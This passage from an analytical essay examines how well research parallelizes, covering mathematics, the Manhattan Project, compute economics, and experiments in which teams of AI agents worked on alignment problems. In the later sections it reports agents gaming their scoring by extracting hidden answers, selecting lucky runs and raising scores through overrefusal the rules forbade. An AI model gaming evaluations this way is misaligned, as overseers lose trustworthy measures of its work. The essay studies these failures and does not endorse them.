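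If they are right, the duplication exponent λ could be low in a large field even when its members never repeat one another's work, because ideas compete for the same readers. But the evidence has gaps. Subjects usually get older as they get bigger, and an old subject may have fewer big discoveries left. Some of the analysis also relies on the disruption index, which falls as reference lists lengthen over time. The finding about concentrated citations doesn't have that problem, but better reviews or search tools could help with a crowded reading list.

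### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics has an unusually clear record of how long problems take to solve, because a conjecture and its proof or refutation each have a date. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collected these dates in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. Among conjectures notable enough to be remembered, about half were still open after a hundred years. The waiting times roughly followed an exponential curve, which implies that an open conjecture has about a 0.7% chance of being resolved each year, however long it has been open.

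If every conjecture needed 25 years of sequential work, none would be settled in the first 25 years and most would be settled fairly soon afterwards. A constant yearly chance of a conjecture being settled looks more like a lottery, in which somebody eventually has the right idea. That kind of search can be done in parallel, since having more people try tends to produce the right idea sooner.

But the number of mathematicians grew enormously over the same period, and if each of them had an independent chance of proving a conjecture, the yearly chance of a proof should have grown too. Perhaps most of the new mathematicians worked on other things or tried the same approaches as their colleagues, or perhaps the remaining problems were harder. The sample is also biased, as AI Impacts acknowledges. A conjecture that somebody proves within a month rarely becomes famous, which makes the typical wait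 look longer than it is. A mixture of easy and hard problems can also hide evidence that proofs depend on a sequence of steps, because the easy problems are solved early and the hard ones remain. I therefore wouldn't put much weight on the curve's shape.

### Projects with many hands

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a government speeding up research with people and money. The full programme was approved in 1942, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. But physicists already had the main idea before it started.

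Nuclear fission took longer to discover than it needed to. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and believed it had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested the same year that the nucleus might have broken into pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up. Strong laboratories in Berlin and Paris worked on the problem for years while accepting Fermi's interpretation. At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann finally found barium, a much lighter element, among the products, and within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the nucleus had split. Having several teams at work had not sped up the discovery much, because they shared the same mistake. One more team that took Noddack seriously might have discovered fission in 1935.

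The engineering was much easier to divide. Nobody knew which way of producing bomb material would work, so the project built, at the same time, plants for several methods of enriching uranium and reactors for making plutonium. Some results still had to wait until a reactor had produced enough plutonium to test. When one had, in 1944, physicists discovered that the material would set itself off too early in the planned gun-type bomb. The laboratory at Los Alamos reorganised around implosion, a design that a small group had been studying since 1943, and tested it within a year. So a large staff can replace a failed design quickly, at least when it understands the physics and somebody has already started on the alternative.

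A slower example from pure mathematics is the classification of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of the whole numbers. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the complete list, in proofs that run to more than 10,000 pages. They could divide the work only after some major advances, including a 255-page proof by Walter Feit and John Thompson in 1963. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a programme for the rest, and different people took different cases. He announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one case had a serious gap, which held up the whole theorem until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004.

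The Polymath projects, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers started in 2009, let anyone contribute to a proof through blog comments. The first found a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics within about seven weeks. A later project built on the work of Yitang Zhang, who in 2013, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. The group improved his argument piece by piece and brought the figure down to 4,680. James Maynard then found a different method, which immediately gave 600, and the group combined it with its own techniques to reach 246. Large numbers of people greatly strengthened both methods within months, after individuals had discovered them.

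In 2010 another Polymath group failed to solve a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed about sequences of plus and minus ones, but reduced it to a more manageable one. Terence Tao solved the original problem in 2015 by combining that reduction with a new result by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł, after a reader of his blog suggested a connection. The group had not found the missing idea, but because of its work the proof followed quickly once the idea appeared, so in Soares's terms, divisible work had shortened a chain.

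Tao's Equational Theories Project, which began in 2024, was well suited to being split among many people. The goal was to determine, for each ordered pair of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, whether the first law implies the second, which made about 22 million questions. Volunteers and computer programs could work on these separately, and the proof-checking program Lean verified the answers, so contributors didn't have to trust each other's work. Simple methods settled the great majority early on, but a small remainder needed new constructions, and the last few of these kept even this project from finishing until the following spring.

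### Institutions that let people work ahead

One reader of Yudkowsky's 2013 post argued that science already has institutions, such as peer review, for making sequential work parallelizable, and that these have let mathematicians explore new areas quickly. On this view, extra researchers would be only slightly less useful in safety than in a more divisible field.

Peer review helps people divide up work in which each step depends on earlier ones. A mathematician who trusts a published theorem can use it without spending a year checking it, and a specialist can take over at the step that suits them. But someone still has to prove the theorem first, and refereeing often takes months. Lean checks proofs faster and more reliably, which is why it could support a project with so many strangers.

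Mathematicians have a better way to work on later steps early, which is to assume the missing step. They have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a proof of the hypothesis would establish all of them at once. The Polymath reduction of Erdős's problem worked in a similar way. Safety researchers can sometimes do the same, for example by studying what to do with a reliable lie detector for AI models before anyone has built one. But people can only do this when they can state precisely what is missing. Nobody in 1935 could have written a useful paper that began "if the right interpretation of Fermi's experiment is true", and Soares thinks alignment is in that position.

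### Mathematics by machine

AI systems may now be changing the pace of mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean. The collection includes a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects, and a result about where the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes, cannot be zero.

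Both answer questions that mathematicians had already posed, in terms they had already defined. If the proofs are right, they show very fast problem solving within existing concepts. They could also contain new concepts, since hard proofs often do, but counting manuscripts can't show whether they do. A better sign would be other mathematicians adopting a definition from one of the papers and using it to solve problems its author had not considered, which takes longer than a few days.

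Much of the checking also remains. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Lean can confirm that a proof follows from its definitions, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims and decide whether the result matters. The 722 papers also do not show whether running more copies of the model helped more than letting one copy think for longer. Testing that would require giving the same unsolved problems to many short runs and to a few long ones, with equal computing power, and comparing the results.

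### From science to alignment

Mathematicians can recognise a correct proof, and Manhattan Project scientists could tell whether a bomb had exploded, but alignment researchers have no similar test to show that a model has the right goals. A large group of them may therefore produce many ideas without finding out which one is good. The life scientists who entered a subfield after its star scientist died are also an imperfect guide to alignment, because they shared a framework for judging what counted as a result.

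Uranium research before 1938 is perhaps the closest parallel to what Soares fears, since capable people did careful experiments but interpreted the results wrongly. It also gives reason to doubt that more time alone would solve the problem, because the field lacked someone who would test an unpopular suggestion. Alignment has fewer researchers than the large fields Chu and Evans studied, so it probably has more room for newcomers with different ideas before they start competing for readers.

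Suppose alignment needs three new concepts, one after another, and each independent group has a 3% chance per year of finding the next one. A single group would need about 33 years per concept on average, or 100 years in total. Ten groups would need just under four years per concept, or about 11 years in total, because they can search for each concept in parallel even though the concepts come in sequence. If all ten groups share the same blind spot, they are little better than one group, and the total goes back towards 100 years.

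Soares could reply that finding a concept is only part of the delay, because researchers then have to learn to think with it before they can see its flaws. If that learning takes five years each time, ten groups would need about 26 years instead of 11, and adding more groups would not shorten the 15 years spent learning. Premise 2 depends mainly on how long this learning takes, which nobody has measured for alignment.

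## How far capabilities research can be run in parallel

A slow search for new concepts puts safety research behind capabilities research only if capabilities research can avoid a similar search. Capabilities researchers have an obvious advantage because they can use scores to judge whether an idea has worked. Many of these scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers, and teams that have never met can work on the same benchmark.

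The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model faster, shows how well capabilities research can be run in parallel. According to an account quoted in *Recursive self-improvement*, from the newsletter metacriticcapital, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published code in early 2024 that trained the model to a fixed level of accuracy in about 45 minutes on eight powerful chips. By January 2025, volunteers had cut the time to three minutes through many changes to the network's design, the training rule and the arithmetic. Ten changes that each cut the time by 24% would give the same fifteenfold speedup, and ten people could look for ten such changes at once.

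The record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025, presumably because entrants had already found the easy gains. Entrants also built on one another's code, so the dates don't show how many of the changes people could have found in parallel and how many worked only because of earlier ones.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expect AI agents to do well on the parts of AI development where trials are cheap, such as rewriting a model's prompts or the software around it. They think agents will find it harder to improve pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Testing whether a change to pre-training still works at full scale is expensive, so researchers may have to think hard about which changes to try.

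Capabilities researchers can also make progress by spending more. Training a model by the same method with ten times the computing power usually produces a better model, and thousands of chips can share the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

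### The steps that have to wait

Training is itself a sequence of steps. The computers measure a model's errors on a batch of text, slightly adjust the numbers that determine its behaviour, and use the adjusted model for the next batch. Many chips can split a batch, but they can't start on the next until they have made the adjustment. Developers can take fewer steps by using bigger batches, but beyond a certain size, increasing the batch hardly reduces the number of steps needed.

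For the largest models, the whole sequence can take months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as a major obstacle to very fast progress if AI systems took over AI research, but argues that better algorithms also make training more efficient. If the first run takes four months and each generation of AI halves the time needed to train the next, the runs take four months, two, one and so on, for a total of less than eight months. But companies often use such gains to train a better model instead of finishing sooner. If every run still takes four months, ten generations take forty months, however many researchers there are.

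Experiments also depend on earlier results. Developers now teach language models to reason partly by rewarding them for correct answers, which works only if a model sometimes gets the answer right. They therefore needed fairly good models before they could make much use of the method.

The longest waits are for construction. A chip factory takes years to build, and a large data centre usually takes more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is much slower than a company could copy an automated researcher if it had the machines. They also cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

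Better algorithms may not make up for a shortage of chips. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, past improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, the computing power available for training limits how much better algorithms can help, and researchers who reach that limit have to wait for more chips.

### More researchers on the same machines

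Experiments already use most of the computing power that AI companies devote to research and development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the final training runs of released models used only about 10% of this computing power at OpenAI in 2024. If a company has enough machines for 100 experiments a month, 50 researchers can run two each per month, but 500 can run only one each every five months. They could spend the wait choosing better experiments or designing smaller ones. How much this would help depends on how well researchers' thinking can replace computing power.

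Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that wants the same research for the least money will increase its computing power per researcher by σ percent. With σ above 1, researchers can replace computing power fairly easily. With σ below 1, extra researchers soon have too little computing power to be useful, and at zero they add nothing without more machines. The usual formula is:

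research effort = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is computing power, L is the number of researchers, and γ is the weight on computing power. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).) With γ at one half and the machines unchanged, adding researchers multiplies research effort as follows:

| Researchers | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
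| 1,000 times as many | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 330 |

The two outer columns correspond to the two estimates that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got from the same data. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 yearly observations. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these data give σ = 2.58.

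The other estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing power got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The choice between the two estimates matters because, if σ is below 1, automated researchers working on a fixed stock of machines could produce ever-accelerating progress only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off the same acceleration.

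Neither estimate is very reliable. The staff figures don't separate researchers from salespeople, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which is what the estimate near zero is supposed to be about. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

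How far capabilities research can be run in parallel probably depends on the kind of work. Someone improving prompts can learn a lot from small trials, while someone redesigning pre-training eventually has to do a large run. If so, most capabilities research would gain from extra workers at first, but the gains would shrink as the work that needs few machines ran out.

### Trammell's limit on useful researchers

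Even with plenty of machines, the number of researchers who can be useful at the same time may be limited. Trammell contrasts duplicated research with production, where a second factory can double the output by copying the first. More researchers help only if somebody can find different useful work for them and combine the results.

AI researchers can't try every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion adjustable numbers could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many even to store. Researchers have to use earlier results to choose which few to try, and this limits how much of the work they can do in parallel.

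Trammell uses "parallelization technology" for the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents on a shared project. In his model, useful research effort is the smaller of two amounts: the effort available and the most that current parallelization technology can handle. If there are 10,000 researchers but the technology can coordinate only 1,000, they achieve what 1,000 would. Trammell thinks this technology has usually improved fast enough that research was limited by the number of researchers instead. If so, we can learn little from history about how much effort the technology can handle.

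He applies this to the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do still better research, and progress gets faster and faster. Suppose that each time AI technology doubles in quality, the number of automated researchers quadruples, but keeping up the same pace takes twice as much useful research as before. What happens then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

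- If it can handle four times as many researchers after each doubling, it never holds them back. When the first doubling takes twelve months, the next ones take six, three and so on, and the whole series fits into two years.
- If it can handle three times as many, some researchers are wasted. The doublings take twelve months, eight, a little over five and so on, and the series fits into three years. There is still an explosion, but a slower one.
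- If it can handle only twice as many, every doubling takes twelve months. Automation may have made progress faster than it was with human researchers, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

The cases come from Trammell, with figures added for illustration. He claims only that a forecast has to include the limit, not that the limit will prevent or even delay an explosion.

Automated researchers may greatly raise the limit on parallel research when they first arrive. They can start with identical knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experimental records. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and the uranium laboratories of the 1930s also made the same mistakes as one another. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams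 more varied than human ones, though they are much less varied now.

To measure the limit, he proposes giving groups of AI agents of increasing size a well-defined research problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and seeing how far each group gets in a fixed period. At some point, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Experimenters could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see whether that point moved. Every group would start from the same code, so differences in their progress would come mainly from group size and not from ideas having become harder to find over the years.

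Larger groups would still get further and run into harder problems before the period ended. The experimenters could correct for this by comparing how long groups took to reach the same record. If ten agents needed twenty days and a hundred needed five, ten times the agents would have gone four times as fast, which gives a duplication exponent λ of 0.6. They would also have to give each agent the same computing power, so that a shortage of machines didn't slow the larger groups. In the accompanying technical paper, Trammell suggests a cheaper study of which past improvements in the speedrun's history work separately and which depended on earlier ones.

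Each training run in the speedrun takes a few minutes, while training one of the largest models takes months. So the experiment could show little about research in which everyone has to wait for a long run to finish, though it could show a good deal about how well agents coordinate.

### Growth rates and the duplication exponent

Economists have included λ in their models since at least 1995, when Charles Jones observed that the number of American scientists and engineers doing research had grown about fivefold since 1950 without making productivity grow faster. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues later found that keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

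Such figures can't separate duplicated work from harder ideas, but they can reveal a ratio. If technology grows at a steady rate, the gain from more researchers (S) and the drag from more advanced technology (A) in the earlier growth equation must cancel out:

λ × (growth rate of S) = β × (growth rate of A)

so λ/β is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research. Both can be measured, at least roughly.

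Forethought's analysis compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. It assumes that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, a compromise between estimates of eight months for training and just under four months for running them. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put the ratio above 1. But it measures research effort by the number of human researchers. If computing power for experiments grew faster than the number of researchers, total effort did too, and the true ratio is lower.

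Cunningham and colleagues include computing power among research inputs. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which makes the ratio 1. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth. The ratio would be about 0.8 if efficiency at the largest scale grows 2.5-fold a year, and about 2.1 if it grows tenfold, as one 2026 estimate suggests.

Even an exact ratio would leave λ unknown. A ratio of 1 fits a field where λ and β are both 1, and also one where both are 0.4. With ten times as many researchers, the first field would immediately progress ten times as fast, but the second only 2.5 times as fast. The ratio measures how much a larger workforce achieves in the long run, after harder ideas have slowed it down. Predicting the immediate effect of a sudden surge of workers requires λ itself. Whitfill and Wu call λ a "parallelization penalty" and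 assume that it is at most 1, but don't estimate it.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI research could now keep accelerating without more staff or machines. They measure AI systems with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. With their ratio of 1, research would keep accelerating only if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by about 15%. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, up from roughly no effect in early 2025. Anthropic's models rose 16 points over the same period, so the reported gain is about 9% a point, which is below the 15% needed. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated even that gain.

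So progress doesn't seem to be self-reinforcing yet, but this conclusion is fragile. If the ratio were 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. METR (2026), the AI-testing organisation where some of the researchers work, calls the calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

Anthropic has published figures that look like an early test of how much parallel labour is worth. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic also said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from below 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means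 Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts of a task under close direction.

Yet in its July system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that the model didn't cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI, roughly a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic added that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. The card is a few weeks older than the count of agents, so the two aren't exactly comparable.

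Other figures also show activity growing more than progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Staff estimated that their productivity had risen fourfold, and the pace of progress apparently didn't double. One reason may be that people still check the results. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

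A formula in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows how tightly the remaining human work can limit the total. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest, unlimited computing power can multiply research capacity by at most:

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how well one research task can substitute for another, and it is below 1. As σ approaches zero, this becomes Amdahl's limit. With σ at 0.5 and α at 0.26, AI could multiply research capacity by at most 1.8, whether the company ran 30,000 agents or 30 million. The limit rises to 4 at α = 0.5 and 100 at α = 0.9. Anthropic's 26% is not quite the same as α, because people supervise the tasks that Claude leads and Claude also speeds up tasks that people lead. But the formula suggests why AI doing a quarter of the work might less than double research capacity, and why the gain could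 grow quickly as AI's share of the work rises.

For the same reason, the figures are weak evidence about λ. If the agents' work was equivalent to ten times as many researchers and progress still didn't double, λ would be below 0.3, but if it was equivalent to only three times as many, λ could be as high as 0.63. Nobody outside the company can tell which is closer, since an agent fixing a small bug counts as much as one designing an experiment. Machines or human attention might also be in short supply, in which case the agents would achieve little even if λ were high.

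All of these figures come from Anthropic, which based its 26% on internal work records such as messages and documents. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and warned that surveys of how much AI helps people tend not to produce well-calibrated answers. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea, which hardly anyone held, that 30,000 agents are worth 30,000 researchers.

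### Nature, measurement and money

Capabilities research seems more parallelizable than safety research at present, largely because its results are easier to measure. But some capabilities results are harder to check than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making models run faster, where each trial takes few resources, than with inventing new network designs. They also think agents that are good at raising benchmark scores may be less good at finding major breakthroughs, such as a model that learns efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings. Such work has no quick score, and it probably gains much less from a thousand extra workers. The difficulty of parallelizing alignment research may therefore be common to all research whose results are hard to check, rather than specific to alignment.

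But the difference may persist even with more funding. Safety researchers can build better tests if somebody pays for them, but money alone may not stop models from recognising that they are being tested. That problem matters much less to someone who only wants a higher score.

Money explains the difference in speed between the two fields better than it explains the difference in parallelizability. The Business Times reported that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, so capabilities research had more than fifteen times as much. (The company counted work that advanced both equally as capabilities.) This gap lets capabilities researchers do far more, but it doesn't change λ in either field. Some of the money pays for better ways to run experiments and coordinate agents, which raises Trammell's limit, though safety researchers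 could use many of the same tools.

The clearest difference inherent to the two fields is that a capabilities team that has run out of ideas can still make progress by training a bigger model. Bigger models often follow instructions better too, but that is not the same as having the right goals. Otherwise, capabilities research may be easier to parallelize largely because its results are easier to measure. Researchers could test this by repeating Trammell's experiment on a safety problem with an equally trusted score. If extra agents helped about as much there as on the NanoGPT speedrun, whether anyone can grade the answers would matter more than whether the problem is about safety or capabilities.

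## Experiments with teams of AI agents doing alignment research

Twice in 2026, researchers working with Anthropic gave teams of AI agents an outcome-gradable alignment problem, meaning one where a trusted score measures how good a proposed solution is. The agents made fast progress, but neither study compared teams of different sizes. Other researchers have compared team sizes, but on problems outside alignment.

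### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In the main task, a small language model judged which of two chat responses was better, and was often wrong. The agents had to find a way to train a larger model on these judgements so that it became more accurate than the small one.

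The score, called "performance gap recovered", compares the student with its teacher and with the best it could have done:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on test questions, and the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on the correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap, so it scores 0.25.

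Two of the study's researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, about 89 each, and cost roughly $18,000 altogether.

Wen and colleagues write that the agents outperformed human researchers, but the humans, who were authors on the paper, were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with working code for the old ones. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked, so the final test served partly as practice, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody knows how the human researchers would have scored with another month and the same freedom.

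Nobody ran a single agent for 800 hours, which would have taken 33 days, so the study can't separate the effect of having nine agents from the effect of letting each one learn by trial and error for 89 hours. Each training run took less than two hours, so an agent had time for more than forty runs in a row within a few days.

The agents' methods worked less well on other tasks and on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. A leading method had scored 0.78 on the chat task, but when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by half a point, which is within the range of chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted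 the method badly, but they also think that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

Some agents also exploited the scoring. They found patterns in the data that gave away answers without the teacher's help, selected lucky runs, or extracted information about hidden answers from the scoring system. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, agents found others. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. More agents would presumably find more loopholes too, and keeping the highest-scoring attempt also keeps the most successful exploit unless somebody notices.

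### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave newer agents a broader job. It covered ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small model to fail less often. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and submitted it for scoring.

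Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed on three to five tests. They combined these shares using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so a method that closed none of the gap on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

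For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. All had at least a year's experience and a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The results don't show whether the agents did better because they had better ideas, made more attempts, or learned between attempts.

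The agents also didn't need many new concepts. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centred on training the model to answer under pressure as it does when asked plainly. AI judges rated the originality of the agents' winning methods for two of the failures at 39 and 42 out of 100, and that of the human ideas at 36 and 41. Chen and colleagues then made agents discard proposals that a judge found unsurprising. The winners' originality ratings rose to 64 and 66, and their test scores didn't fall, although in a separate behavioural check one of the more original methods did much better and the other did worse. Agents can therefore be pushed towards less obvious methods, but this is a long way from replacing a field's basic concepts, which is what Soares thinks alignment needs.

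The improvements carried over better than in April. For every failure, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further checks kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods also reduced almost every failure in audits where another AI system invented scenarios to provoke it. Using several tests at once seems to have been essential. When a team worked on a single test for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test but 2% and −12% on two related tests.

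A higher score did not always mean a safer model. In the prompt-injection audits, where 10 is worst, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method from the agents' ranking scored 2.5 and the winner scored 2.1. For deception, the mid-ranked method did about as well as the winner. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of these two failures, too few to show whether the gains level off. If they do, a larger team could keep raising the score long after it stopped making the model much safer.

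The study has other limits. The models' ability to follow detailed instructions fell in all ten cases, by up to 12 points, and the check on general abilities was too imprecise to rule out drops of that size. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. They also warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research, and that researchers at leading AI companies might have had stronger ideas than their 28 participants.

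In a separate trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours they tested more than fifty sets of training data. The best set brought the model to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is more encouraging than that of April's trial on a production model, but the agents were optimising for the audit used to measure it.

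### Copies that settle on the same idea

Both studies bear on Trammell's worry that copies of one model would be too alike to make good research teams. In the April study, each of the nine agents started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without suggestions. Those agents soon converged on a few approaches, made slower progress and had a lower final score, though it was still almost three times the human baseline.

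To measure the crowding, Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families, such as filtering the data or combining several models. At each stage, the researchers calculated the entropy of the team's ideas:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If all nine agents work on one family, H is zero. If they divide evenly among three families, H is 1.6 bits, and if each works on a different family, it is 3.2 bits. H fell quickly in the team without suggestions but stayed high in the team with them.

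So a sentence or two of guidance per agent apparently reduced duplication, which would be a very easy way to improve what Trammell calls parallelization technology. More detailed guidance worked less well. In early trials, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and progress was much worse. Most of the ideas fell into a few types, and many that sounded good failed in practice. Agents that chose their next step after seeing the last result could drop such ideas early. Planning all the experiments at once makes them easier to run in parallel, but it prevents agents from using early results to choose later experiments.

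The August study makes the benefit of different starting points less certain. Chen and colleagues ran three kinds of five-agent team on jailbreaks, seven times each. Some teams started with no human idea, some with one shared human idea, and some with a different human idea for each agent. Teams with five ideas began with more variety than teams with one (1.9 bits versus 1.5), but lost this advantage within about twenty attempts. By the second half, all three kinds were near 0.4 bits, which is roughly the variety when eleven of every twelve attempts belong to the same family. The extra ideas did not improve the final score.

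The April study apparently ran only one team of each kind, so the difference between them may have been partly luck. The studies also differed in the problem, the agents and the kind of guidance. Vague directions might keep agents working on different approaches for longer than finished proposals that they can compare on a shared leaderboard.

Agreement can be useful, because researchers should abandon an approach when a colleague finds a better one. On two of the ten failures, the agents switched from one kind of training to another that was doing better. But once all the agents are refining the same method, an additional agent has less to contribute. Across the ten failures, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run.

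Progress also leveled off in two longer runs. Chen and colleagues had twelve agents work for a week on all ten failures at once, with eight chips each. On the larger of two models, the agents found their best acceptable method after about half the week. Of the 112 submissions that followed, the only ones that scored higher did so by making the model refuse more harmless requests, which the rules forbade. The agents may therefore have faced a real trade-off as well as a shortage of ideas.

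### Teams of different sizes

Neither Anthropic study measures the returns to parallel labour, because neither varied team size while keeping the task the same. Both teams in the April study had nine agents. The August study used five agents on most problems, eight in one side experiment and twelve in the week-long runs.

A better source is a study of machine-learning contests by researchers at Meta and two British universities. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, ran one, two, four or eight agents on 30 past contests and gave each agent its own chip. The agents drew on a common store of earlier solutions, which they modified or combined. The scores below are the average percentage of human entrants that the system would have beaten, with a margin of error of three to four points:

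| Team | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 agents | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 agents | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 agents, starting afresh each time | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| 8 agents, marking their own work | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Eight agents did at least as well in three hours as one agent did in 24. By that comparison, they were about eight times as fast, which would put the duplication exponent λ near 1. But eight agents did no better than four after either one day or three days. Work can parallelize almost perfectly across a small team yet hardly benefit from a few more agents, so a single value of λ may not describe both cases.

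In the fourth row, the agents did not build on any earlier solutions, including their own. They quickly matched what one agent reached in three days, then almost stopped improving. Parallel attempts helped much more when agents could also build on earlier solutions. Removing the shared forum also lowered the August agents' score on one failure, from 23% of the gap to 17%, but each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by more than 6 percentage points.

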